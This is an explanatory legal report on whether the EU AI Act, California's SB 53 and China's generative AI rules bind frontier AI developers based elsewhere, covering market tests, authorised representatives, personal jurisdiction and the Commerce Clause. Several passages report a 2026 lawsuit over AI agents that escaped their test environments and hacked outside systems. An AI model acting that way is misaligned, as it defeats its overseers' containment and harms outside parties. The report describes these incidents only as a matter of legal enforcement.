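# Which Frontier AI Developers Are Reached by Chinese, EU and California Law

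## What are the three sets of rules, and how can a law reach a developer in another country?

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time. Three sets of rules can apply to them directly: the European Union's AI Act, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), and China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. Most of these companies are based in the United States or China, and most have users in many other countries. EU law can therefore bind a company in Hangzhou that has no office in Europe. Whether a law reaches a foreign developer depends on that law's test for which companies it covers.

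### Models, compute and access

A frontier model is general-purpose and can write prose, translate, program a computer and carry out long tasks, whereas older AI systems did a single job such as filtering spam. The frontier moves as developers release new models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, scores models on a common index. In its data to the end of 2025, every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months and a minimum of four.

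Capability is hard to define in a statute and harder to measure in advance, so the EU and California both use training compute as a stand-in to single out such models. To train a model, a developer runs huge quantities of text and other data through it and repeatedly adjusts its numerical parameters, or weights, to improve its outputs. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, so 10^26 FLOP is ten times 10^25. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023, and that xAI used about 3.5 × 10^26 for Grok 3 two years later, some seventeen times as much. Policy papers sometimes confuse these totals with speeds. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws from the Washington think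 tank CSIS, defines FLOPs as operations per second, which is a measure of how fast a chip runs.

A developer can let people use its model in several ways, and the differences matter legally. With an app such as ChatGPT, people type into a website or phone program that the developer runs. With an API (application programming interface), another company's software sends requests to the model over the internet and gets answers, so a bank or start-up can build its own product on the model. In both cases, the weights (the model's parameters) stay on computers that the developer or its cloud partner controls. A developer that releases open weights publishes them, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own machines.

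Many companies mix these methods. Epoch AI's data list OpenAI's GPT-5 under API access and its gpt-oss-120b as open weights. Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3-235B but offered the larger Qwen3-Max through an API. A developer that runs an app or an API can see roughly where its customers are and block those in a given country, but it can't block people there from using weights it has already published.

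### The three regimes

The EU AI Act is a regulation, so it applies directly in every member state. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and has taken effect in stages. Since 2 August 2025 it has placed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which others can build into many products. A provider is, roughly, the company that develops such a model and puts it on the EU market under its own name. All providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Providers of the most advanced models, those "with systemic risk", must also address risks of large-scale harm, including from cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control.

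Nobody could enforce these duties for the first year. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models, which it exercises through its AI Office, began on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act, had come into force on 27 July. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes its main effects as later deadlines, lighter requirements for some businesses and several new prohibitions. The best-known delay concerns "high-risk" AI systems, which are those with sensitive uses such as hiring. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, written while the Omnibus was still a proposal, points out that this delay does not directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models.

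SB 53 is a state statute that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, though The National Law Review notes that some provisions do not apply until 2027. The act mainly requires disclosure. Under the enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Developers with large revenues must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the act defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The act is milder than SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. New York and Illinois have since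 adopted similar frontier laws. CSIS judges that the EU regime still covers more models, more risks and a wider set of harms than any of the state laws.

California passed more AI laws in 2026, including AB 1405 and SB 813, which create a state-recognised system of independent AI audits, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). In September, Governor Newsom also ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations, as Kuang reported in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). SB 53's definitions may also change, because the act requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether the legislature should update the meanings of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer".

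China's Interim Measures are older than the EU and California laws. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued them with six other government bodies in July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August. They are administrative rules, which rank below laws passed by the National People's Congress. Ministries can write such rules much faster, and these took about three months. Providers of generative AI services, which under the Measures means whoever offers the service, must keep unlawful content out of their outputs and protect personal data and intellectual property. Many must also pass a security assessment and complete a filing with the CAC before they open a service to the public.

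The April 2023 draft was broader, but after public comment the drafters limited the measures to services for the general public. This excluded companies and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. The measures are meant to be interim, as Chinese regulators often test an approach in provisional rules before settling on a higher-ranking law. In the meantime, they have added detail through technical standards, such as the security requirements for generative AI services that a national standards committee issued in February 2024.

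### How a law attaches to a company

The simplest link between a company and a law is the company's seat, the place where it has its head office or legal registration. Much of company law works this way. A seat test is easy to apply, but it leaves a gap in product regulation because a foreign competitor can sell the same product to the same customers without following the rule.

A market test closes that gap by binding whoever supplies the product within the territory. European product-safety law has long done this. A toy maker in Shenzhen must meet EU toy standards for the toys it sells in the EU, but not for those it sells in Brazil. A test based on where users are is similar, and for an online service the two often give the same result, but they can differ. A model may be on a market because a business there can license it, even if no member of the public uses it. A free website may have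 thousands of users in a country where its owner has never tried to do business.

Legislators can also define the companies a law covers by what they have done or by whether they exceed a certain size. Such a test does not by itself depend on where a company is located, but a state that uses one still needs some connection to the companies it wants to bind. In the United States, the limits on that connection come largely from constitutional law.

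According to the law firm Cooley, the AI Act applies to companies that place AI on the EU market, wherever they are. The Interim Measures apply to services open to the public in mainland China. SB 53 applies to developers that train a model above a compute threshold, and its heavier duties apply only to those with large revenues.

None of the three sets of rules uses the location of a company's headquarters as its main test. A company therefore cannot escape any of them just by being based elsewhere, and it can fall under all three at once. A developer may also fall outside the rules of its own country. For example, the Interim Measures may not cover a Chinese developer that trains its models in Beijing but offers nothing to the Chinese public.

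### The developers and where they sit

Fifteen companies account for most of the models at or near the frontier. Seven are American, seven are Chinese, and one, Mistral, is based in the European Union.

| Developer | Best-known models | Head office |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT | San Francisco, California |
| Anthropic | Claude | San Francisco, California |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini | London; parent company in Mountain View, California |
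| Meta | Llama | Menlo Park, California |
| xAI | Grok | Palo Alto, California; part of SpaceX (Texas) since February 2026 |
| Microsoft | Phi, MAI | Redmond, Washington |
| Amazon | Nova | Seattle, Washington |
| Mistral | Mistral, Magistral | Paris |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | Hangzhou |
| Alibaba | Qwen | Hangzhou |
| Moonshot | Kimi | Beijing |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | GLM | Beijing |
| MiniMax | MiniMax | Shanghai |
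| ByteDance | Doubao | Beijing |
| Tencent | Hunyuan | Shenzhen |

Google DeepMind is hard to classify because Epoch AI assigns its models to both the United States and the United Kingdom. Its London office does not make it an EU company for the purposes of the AI Act, since Britain has left the EU. Microsoft and Amazon train their own models and also rent out other developers' models through their cloud services.

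### Being bound and being made to comply

A law's text determines whether it covers a company, but whether anyone can enforce it against that company is a practical matter. An authority has to find out what the company did, and it needs something within its reach to act on, such as money, staff or customers, so the company's seat becomes important again.

California's dispute with OpenAI suggests why it is easier to enforce a law against a local developer. The state's Attorney General enforces SB 53's civil penalties (Morrison Foerster, 2025). In November 2026 the Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a series of incidents that summer in which the company's AI agents had escaped their test environments and hacked outside systems. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the state's investigations by answering subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information"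 and some redacted documents (Johnson, 2026). Johnson does not mention SB 53, so the case is better evidence of an attorney general's general powers than of how that act works. Still, Bonta could subpoena a company in San Francisco and take it to a local court. He would probably need Chinese authorities' help to get documents or collect a penalty from a developer in Hangzhou with no office or assets in the United States.

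Compute thresholds can be hard for outsiders to check because a model's training compute is often not public. Epoch AI, for example, lists the training compute of Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro as unknown. SB 53 seems to account for this problem, since it directs the Department of Technology to favour definitions that people other than the developer can verify.

SB 53 also has opponents in Washington. A December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that in June 2026 two House members, one from each party, released a draft bill that would stop states from making or enforcing laws aimed at AI model development for three years. If Congress passed a bill like this, California could have to suspend enforcement of SB 53, even against developers in the state.

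In Europe, the Commission has the legal power to demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing, order a provider to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). When reporters asked about the OpenAI incidents in September 2026, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that "in extreme cases" it could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (AFP, quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). For a foreign company with European customers, losing access to the market is probably a stronger threat than a fine, because the Commission can impose it without having to collect money abroad. The threat is much weaker for open-weight models, because an order to the developer does not remove copies that people have already downloaded.

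The AI Office has begun to use these powers. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers before the Office, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that it sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the right to do so. He says its approach until then had been very cooperative. Staffing limits what the Office can do. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The think tank Pour Demain, in a study cited by Lawfare, recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Office also depends heavily on what companies choose to reveal. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI break-in from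 a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

Chinese regulators have little power over an American company with no business in China, but they can have its website and API blocked at the network level, as they have done for years with foreign search engines and social networks. They have almost complete power over DeepSeek and Tencent, whose offices, staff and main user base are in China.

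## When does the EU AI Act bind a developer based outside Europe?

The EU AI Act binds a developer based outside Europe once it places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market. Article 2(1)(a) covers such providers "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union" (current text, artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 2*), so developers in Hangzhou and San Francisco face the same test. The Digital Omnibus did not change this rule. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks the July 2026 changes to the Act, shows no amendment to Article 2(1)(a).

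Whether the Act binds a developer based outside Europe depends on three definitions in Article 3. A provider is a person, company or public body that develops a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. Placing on the market means making the model available on the EU market for the first time. Making available means supplying the model for distribution or use on that market in the course of a commercial activity. A developer can meet all three definitions without charging anyone, wherever its offices or servers are.

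### What counts as placing a model on the market

For concrete cases, developers have to consult the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has said that it will base its enforcement on them. The Commission does not appear to have revised them since July 2025. Its online copy of the Act (*Article 53*) includes the Omnibus amendments and still links to the 2025 guidelines.

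Under the guidelines, a developer places a model on the market when, for the first time in the EU, it:

- offers the model through an API;
- uploads it to a public catalogue, hub or repository for direct download;
- releases it in a software library or package;
- supplies a physical copy;
- offers it through a cloud computing service;
- copies it onto a customer's own infrastructure;
- builds it into a chatbot that people use on a website;
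- builds it into a mobile app that people get from an app store;
- uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU.

Recital 97 of the Act lists APIs, downloads, libraries and physical copies as ways of placing a model on the market. (Recitals are explanatory passages at the start of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they create no duties by themselves.) The Commission added the other ways, which mostly extend the list in small steps. For example, a copy on a customer's server is much like a physical copy. Chatbots and apps are less obvious, because users receive the model's answers but not the model itself. However, recital 97 also treats a model as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own AI system and makes that system available there. Internal use has the weakest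 basis in the text, because a company that keeps a model to itself does not obviously supply it to anyone.

The word "commercial" excludes some releases. A company that gives a model away to attract customers for its paid services is probably acting commercially, but a university that publishes one only for other researchers may not be. The European Commission seems to take a similar view. When it chose 10^23 FLOP of training compute as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose, it disregarded several smaller models because non-commercial groups had trained them purely for research.

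Under the guidelines, a company that commissions a model from another company and releases it is the provider. For a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator. A developer that uploads a model to somebody else's repository remains the provider, so a Chinese lab does not pass its duties to an American website by publishing its weights there.

The Act can bind a developer that deals with no one in Europe. Suppose a Hangzhou developer licenses its model to an app maker in Singapore, which launches an app built on the model in Germany. The European Commission considers the model to be on the EU market once the app is. It treats the Hangzhou developer as the model's provider unless the developer has excluded distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", in which case it treats the app maker as the provider.

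The Commission says it wants every general-purpose model used in the EU to comply with the Act. This makes sense as policy, since otherwise a developer could avoid its duties by selling through a company abroad. But the Commission's reading fits less closely with Article 3, which defines a provider as someone who places the model on the market. In this example, the app maker brought the model to Germany, and a developer could use that fact to contest the Commission's reading in court.

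### Does it matter where people use the output?

Article 2(1)(c) goes further than the market test by covering providers and deployers outside the EU "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its work. If an advertising agency in Shenzhen uses a chatbot to write slogans for a client in Munich, this rule could cover both the agency and the chatbot's maker, even if neither offers an AI system in the EU.

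If the rule also covered models, almost every frontier developer would be subject to the Act, because text a model generates anywhere can end up in Europe. Developers would gain little by keeping their models off the EU market.

The Act's wording weighs against this reading. The Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which is the product that people use. For example, GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT is a system built on it. Article 2(1)(a) names both systems and models, but Article 2(1)(c) names only systems. The drafters could have included both, as they did in the research exemptions later in the same article, which refer to "AI systems or AI models". The European Commission also cites only Article 2(1)(a) when it explains how the model rules reach developers outside the EU.

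Some lawyers describe the rule more broadly. Slaughter and May's *AI Act Essentials*, a short guide for clients, says the Act covers developers of both AI systems and general-purpose models when someone uses their AI's output in the EU. The firm gives no argument for including models and may have combined two rules in one sentence, so the Act's own text is better evidence.

A developer may therefore have no duties for its model but still have some for its chatbot. Article 50(2), for example, requires providers of AI systems to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video as AI-generated. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, gave providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 until 2 December 2026 to comply.

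### The authorised representative

Under Article 54, a provider based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it places a model on the market. The representative does not have to be an employee or a subsidiary, and some firms, including Mätzler's, offer the service commercially.

The explanatory page *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* lists the representative's duties. The representative checks that the provider has prepared its technical documentation and met its other obligations, and keeps copies of the documents for ten years. It gives the AI Office information on request and helps the authorities with investigations. If it discovers or suspects that the provider is breaking the rules, it must end the arrangement and immediately tell the AI Office why. This last duty could help the Office, which may otherwise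 know little about a company based outside Europe.

Providers of some open-source models do not need a representative. To qualify, a provider must release the model under a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and redistribute it, and must publish its weights and information about its architecture and use. Such a provider is also exempt from the technical documentation duties, but must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

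The open-source exception does not apply to models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10^25 FLOP of training compute, so many of the largest open-weight models probably fall outside it. The European Commission also interprets "free and open-source" strictly. A licence does not qualify if it allows only research use, forbids redistribution, or requires a separate agreement once a product passes a certain number of users. A model also does not qualify if people can use it only on the developer's own website and have to pay or see paid advertisements there. Developers may verify users' identities for safety reasons, as long as they do not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin.

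The exception for open models below the systemic-risk tier may leave the AI Office with nobody in the EU to contact about them. The representative gives the Office a contact in Europe for a foreign developer, and a developer that only publishes weights is especially likely to have no other presence there.

### Models released before August 2025

Under Article 111(3), providers that placed a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring it into line with the Act. The duties already apply to newer models.

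Only a release in the EU counts in deciding whether a model gets the later deadline. A Chinese developer that launched a model at home in March 2025 but first offered it in the EU that October does not get the later deadline, though it would have if it had also launched the model in the EU in March.

The extra time to comply, which runs until 2027, may also cover later versions of a model. The European Commission considers a model's life to begin with its large pre-training run, the main stage of training that builds its general abilities, and counts everything the developer does to it afterward as work on the same model. A developer that released a model in the EU in June 2025 and has fine-tuned it several times since can therefore argue that the 2027 deadline covers the latest version. A new pre-training run would produce a new model, which would not get the extra time.

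Compliance may also be easier for these older models. Their providers do not have to retrain them, or make them unlearn material, where this is impossible or where recovering information about the training data would be a disproportionate burden. They must disclose and justify such gaps in their copyright policy and training summary. The later deadline matters less for closed models as developers replace them, but it may matter longer for open weights, which people can keep using for years.

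### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Omnibus left unchanged most of the rules for general-purpose models, including Articles 53 and 54, the fines for model providers and the 2027 deadline. The summary *Digital Omnibus on AI* says the Omnibus did not roll back anything already in force.

Providers can use voluntary codes of practice to demonstrate compliance. The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to approve such a code formally and give it general validity across the EU. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result. The passage about formal approval in the 2025 guidelines is therefore out of date.

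For a foreign developer with its own chatbot, the new rules on AI systems probably matter more. The Omnibus makes the AI Office the sole supervisor of most systems built on a model from the same developer or corporate group. The Office can demand access to such a system, inspect the company remotely or on site, and impose daily penalty payments until the company cooperates. On-site inspections are limited to premises in the EU, so staff could enter a developer's building in Dublin but not its headquarters in San Francisco or Hangzhou.

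### One developer, four choices

A company in Hangzhou or San Francisco might train a large language model using well over 10^23 FLOP and first release it in 2026 under its own name. In either city, whether the Act binds the company depends on how it releases the model.

#### It sells API access to a firm in Paris

The Act binds a developer based outside Europe even if it sells API access to its model to only one firm in Paris. The Commission lists API access as a way of placing a model on the EU market, the sale is clearly commercial, and Article 3 sets no minimum number of customers. The developer must appoint an authorised representative before the firm gets access. If the firm builds an AI system on the model and sells it in the EU, the firm becomes the provider of that system, while the developer remains the provider of the model.

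This case leaves little doubt unless the parties move the deal abroad. If the firm's subsidiary in Singapore bought access to the model and used it only there, the developer would not be supplying the model for use on the EU market. But if the subsidiary then sold a product in France that contained the model, the Commission would consider the model to be on the EU market.

#### It posts the weights on a public repository

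The Act very probably also binds a developer outside Europe that uploads its model to a public repository run by someone else. The guidelines list such uploads as a way of placing a model on the market, and the developer is still the provider. If the licence is genuinely open and the model does not have systemic risk, the developer does not need a representative or technical documentation, but it must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used for training.

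It is unclear whether every upload counts as a supply to the EU market. The Commission's example, an upload "for direct download on the Union market", could cover any site that people in the EU can open, or only a release that the developer in some way aims at them. The broader reading fits better with the rest of the guidelines, under which a developer that wants to stay out of the EU market is expected to exclude it clearly. Still, a lab that posted its weights only on a Chinese-language site and had no European customers could argue that it had not supplied the EU market. A lab with no commercial activity could also argue that the Act does not cover it, but a company that sells other AI services would find that argument hard to make.

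#### It blocks EU users

A developer outside Europe may keep its weights private and offer its model only through an app and an API. If it rejects connections and billing addresses from the EU and keeps the app out of European app stores from the start, it has not placed the model on the EU market and has no duties as a model provider. This holds even if customers elsewhere send the model's output to Europe, although the Act's rule on output used in the EU could still cover the developer's chatbot as an AI system.

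People can get around a location-based block by using a virtual private network (VPN) to disguise where they are. A few such users would hardly make the developer a supplier to the EU market, but it would have a weaker case if it knew that it was billing thousands of Europeans and did nothing. The European Commission gives no example that settles when users who evade a block make the developer a supplier.

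Business customers abroad are a larger gap, because a company in Singapore could still build the model into a product and sell it in Germany even if the developer blocks European connections. To avoid becoming the provider in that case, the developer also needs to tell its customers clearly that they may not distribute or use the model in the EU, including inside their own products. The internal-use example in the guidelines could also matter if the developer itself uses the model in ways that affect the rights of people in the EU.

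Blocking access in Europe also comes too late if the developer has already offered the model there. The developer can stop supplying the model, but it became a provider when it placed the model on the market.

#### It bars EU use in its licence

An open-weight developer can probably stay outside the Act by publishing its weights under a licence that clearly forbids use in the EU, including the use of products that contain the model. If another company ignores the ban and sells such a product in the EU, the Commission would treat that company as the model's provider.

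This is the least certain of the four cases. The Commission wrote its rule on exclusions for models that a developer supplies outside the EU and another company brings in. It did not say whether a licence forbidding use in the EU is enough when people there can download the files directly. The developer could argue that it does not supply a model "for use" on a market where it forbids all use. The Commission could reply that the files are available there in practice and that the developer could have asked the repository to restrict downloads.

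The developer could also undermine the ban by advertising the model to European businesses, since a clause deep in the licence would then not look very clear or unequivocal. If the licence stopped European companies from using the weights but let companies elsewhere sell products containing them in Europe, the Act could still bind the developer through those products.

If a licence's ban on EU use failed to keep the developer outside the Act, the developer would be worse off than with an ordinary open licence. The Act's open-source exception requires a licence that lets anyone use the model almost without restrictions, so a licence that excludes the EU would very likely not qualify. The developer would then have to prepare technical documentation and appoint an authorised representative, even if its model was too small to pose systemic risk. It would have a stronger case for being outside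 the Act if it also blocked EU downloads.

### Can the EU enforce these duties abroad?

A developer with no staff or assets in the EU could decide to ignore the Act. The AI Office can't inspect its premises, and courts in China or the United States may refuse to enforce a fine. The authorised representative required by the Act would give the Office someone to contact, but a developer that ignores its other duties is unlikely to appoint one.

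People usually reply that the Commission can still order the model off the market, and that the developer would then lose its European customers. But a developer could ignore this order too, so much of the pressure would have to come from companies between the developer and its users.

The Paris firm that buys API access, for example, needs the developer's documentation to understand the model and meet its own obligations. Because the firm builds on another company's model, the Act lets it complain to the AI Office if the developer breaks the rules. It would also take a serious commercial risk by continuing to build on a model that the Commission had ordered off the market. App stores and cloud companies with European business have similar reasons to be careful.

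The AI Office has stronger tools against a chatbot built on the developer's own model, because the Omnibus gives it the powers of a market surveillance authority under the EU's general product rules. As a last resort against a serious risk, the Office can require internet companies to restrict access to a website. It could do this to a foreign chatbot even if the developer never replied.

How well these rules work depends on how much the developer earns in Europe. A company that sells API access to hundreds of European firms has a strong reason to comply, while one that gives away its model weights and has no European customers has much less reason to.

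*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. These are its best-known inquiries so far, but both companies have many European customers to lose, so their response would be weak evidence of how a developer with no European business would behave.

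## Does California's SB 53 bind developers outside California?

SB 53 covers any "person" who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP, and it has no territorial test of its own. Taken literally, it includes a lab in Hangzhou that trained such a model but has never had a user in California. The EU AI Act, by contrast, applies once a developer places a model on the EU market.

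California courts are unlikely to apply SB 53 to every frontier developer regardless of its connection to the state. Constitutional rules limit which companies a state can sue and what commerce it can regulate, and California judges presume that state statutes do not govern conduct elsewhere. SB 53 still very probably binds developers in other American states if they offer their models to Californians. It probably also binds a Chinese lab that has a popular app in California and meets the compute threshold, but it may not bind a lab that only publishes model weights.

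### A definition with no place in it

SB 53's definitions don't require a developer to be "doing business in California", although people sometimes describe the law that way. In the enacted text on AGORA, to "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, and the third party could be anywhere. The victims of a "catastrophic risk" don't have to be Californians either. The whistleblower provisions mention counties where a person "resides or transacts business", but only to determine which California court can hear an employee's request for an injunction.

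Other California statutes specify a connection to the state. Its main privacy law covers companies that do business in California. AB 2013, a 2024 law on training data, applies to generative AI that developers make available to Californians. SB 942, also from 2024, applies to systems publicly accessible within the state. A court could conclude that the legislature left such a condition out of SB 53 on purpose, or that it relied on the limits that apply to every state law.

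Unlike SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has an explicit territorial limit. It applies only if a model is "developed, deployed, or operating" at least partly in New York. The amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026 replaced much of the act with California's definitions but kept this limit, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York will then have a register of large developers, which California does not, and these developers will have to file a statement with the state's regulator, including their New York addresses and contacts, before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state.

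New York's wording is also somewhat unclear. If someone in Brooklyn downloads a Chinese lab's weights and runs them on a rented server, the model is arguably "operating" in New York, even though the lab has done nothing there.

The legislative record contains little evidence about whether SB 53 binds developers outside California. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a detailed analysis for a hearing two weeks before the act became law, does not discuss territorial reach. It lists DeepSeek's R1 among examples of modern frontier models. It also quotes three trade groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, which complained that the bill's revenue test would leave out small companies with powerful models, such as DeepSeek. The groups were assuming that the bill could otherwise cover DeepSeek, which is based in Hangzhou. But a lobbying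 letter is weak evidence of what legislators intended, and R1 probably used far less compute than the act's threshold.

### Can a California court hear the case?

A California court needs personal jurisdiction, which is power over a particular defendant, before it can order a company to pay. California law lets the state's courts exercise this power whenever the US Constitution allows it.

A state's courts can hear almost any claim against a company that is "at home" in that state. In *Daimler AG v. Bauman* (2014), the US Supreme Court held that a company is normally at home in the state where it is incorporated or has its principal place of business. Daimler's large car sales in California did not make it at home there.

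For other companies, the claim must be connected to something the company chose to do in the state, and it must be reasonable to make the company defend itself there. The connection can be fairly loose. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court* (2021), the Supreme Court let people sue Ford in the states where their accidents happened because Ford advertised, sold and repaired the same models there, even though it had originally sold those particular cars in other states.

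Online services raise a harder question, because a company may treat users everywhere alike. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, addressed this in *Briskin v. Shopify* (2025). Brandon Briskin, a Californian, used his phone to buy clothes from an online shop. He alleged that Shopify, the Canadian company that processed his payment, put tracking software on the phone and used his data to build a profile of him. Shopify replied that it did the same to shoppers everywhere and had not aimed its conduct at California. Sitting en banc (with a larger panel than usual), the court ruled for Briskin by ten votes to one. The majority held that a company does not have to single out California if it knowingly reaches into devices there as part of its regular business.

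*Briskin* makes it easier to sue a foreign developer with an app, but it might not control a case under SB 53. The Attorney General would probably sue in state court, and California judges don't have to follow the Ninth Circuit's reading of the federal Constitution, though they may find it persuasive. They do have to follow the California Supreme Court, which took a narrower view in *Pavlovich v. Superior Court* (2002), a case about conduct that looks a lot like an open-weight release. Pavlovich ran a website that published a program for getting around the copy protection on DVDs. He had no business in California, and the court held 4–3 that posting the code on a passive website did not give California jurisdiction over him, even if he knew that it could hurt the film industry there.

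### Does the act apply to conduct elsewhere?

A court with power over a developer must still decide whether SB 53 applies to what the developer did. Cooley points out that California courts generally presume that state law does not apply outside the state. The legislature can override this presumption expressly, or its intent to do so can be inferred from the statute's purpose, subject matter or history.

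The leading modern case is *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011). Oracle, which then had its headquarters in California, employed instructors who lived in Arizona and Colorado and sometimes travelled to California to teach. The California Supreme Court held that the state's overtime law covered their full days of work in California. But it refused to apply the state's Unfair Competition Law to overtime they worked in other states, even though Oracle had decided in California not to pay them for it.

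The presumption does not protect a company that acts in California and harms people elsewhere. In *Diamond Multimedia v. Superior Court* (1999), the same court let investors from other states sue under a California securities law because the alleged market manipulation had happened in California. OpenAI's incidents in the summer of 2026 are similar, because OpenAI is in San Francisco and several of the known victims were outside the state.

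It is hard to say where a violation of SB 53 happens. A developer violates the act mostly by failing to do something, such as publish a transparency report on its website or report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. A company in Seattle could argue that any such failure happens in Seattle. California could answer that the report was due in California, where officials and the public needed it. That answer may be too broad, since it would let a state regulate conduct anywhere in the world by requiring someone to file a report with it.

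A court could avoid most of the difficulty by reading "deploy" to mean "deploy in California". That reading would fit the transparency report, which a developer must publish when it releases a new model. It fits the safety framework less well, because a large developer must publish one whether or not it releases anything. A court would have to find some other link to California for that duty.

### State borders and the Commerce Clause

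The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states and with foreign nations. Courts infer from this power that states may not discriminate against or unduly burden that commerce, even when Congress has not legislated. They call this rule the dormant Commerce Clause.

The Supreme Court last reconsidered the Constitution's implied limits on state regulation of interstate commerce in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens. Almost all of the pork that Californians eat comes from other states, so the ban mostly affected farmers elsewhere. The producers argued that a state law is almost automatically invalid if its practical effect is to control business in other states. All nine justices rejected that rule. Five also rejected the producers' second claim, that the law's burdens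 clearly outweighed its local benefits, but they disagreed about why, and courts can still apply that balancing test.

Critics of state frontier laws rely mainly on that test. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (2025), Matt Perault and Jai Ramaswamy accept that states may punish harmful uses of AI within their borders. But they object to state rules on how companies develop models, because a developer can't easily build one model for California and another for Texas, and much of the cost falls on companies and users outside the state. Both work for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which has invested in OpenAI, xAI and Mistral and has helped fund a political campaign against state AI regulation.

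In congressional testimony in 2025, Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law based a version of the argument on democratic accountability. He argued that Californians shouldn't decide how developers train models that the whole country uses, because people in other states can't vote out California's legislators. He wants Congress to set the rules for training. The White House has taken up similar arguments, and in a December 2025 order it told the new federal task force to consider Commerce Clause challenges to state AI laws.

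Pork producers made much the same argument and lost, although Iowa farmers can't vote in California either and changing how they house pigs is expensive. SB 53 treats local and outside developers alike, and it mainly requires documents, which a company can publish once for every state. Cooley thinks developers can use one compliance programme for California and New York if they allow for some differences, such as the deadline for reporting incidents, which is 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. Anthropic, which supported SB 53, told the Assembly committee that the bill would formalise what it and many other frontier companies already did. Anthropic also had an interest in the bill, because a law that requires its existing practices requires few changes from it and binds its competitors.

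The pork comparison has one weakness, which is that California's ban applied only to pork sold in California, while SB 53 has no such condition. The justices in *Pork Producers* did not rule out challenges to laws that directly regulate transactions with no connection to the state. In *Sam Francis Foundation v. Christie's* (2015), the Ninth Circuit had already struck down one such rule, California's requirement that residents pay artists a royalty on art they sold outside the state.

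The critics have a good case against SB 53's literal wording but a much weaker one against applying it to developers that offer models in California. If a court found one application unconstitutional, the act's severability clause would preserve the others. A company in Redmond with millions of Californian users would therefore be unlikely to avoid the act by arguing that its definition also covers a company in Hangzhou with no users in the state.

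### Foreign companies and foreign commerce

Courts apply a stricter version of the rule when a state burdens trade with other countries. In *Japan Line v. County of Los Angeles* (1979), the county taxed Japanese companies' shipping containers that passed briefly through its ports, although Japan already taxed them in full. The Supreme Court struck down the tax because it caused double taxation and stopped the United States from speaking "with one voice" on foreign trade.

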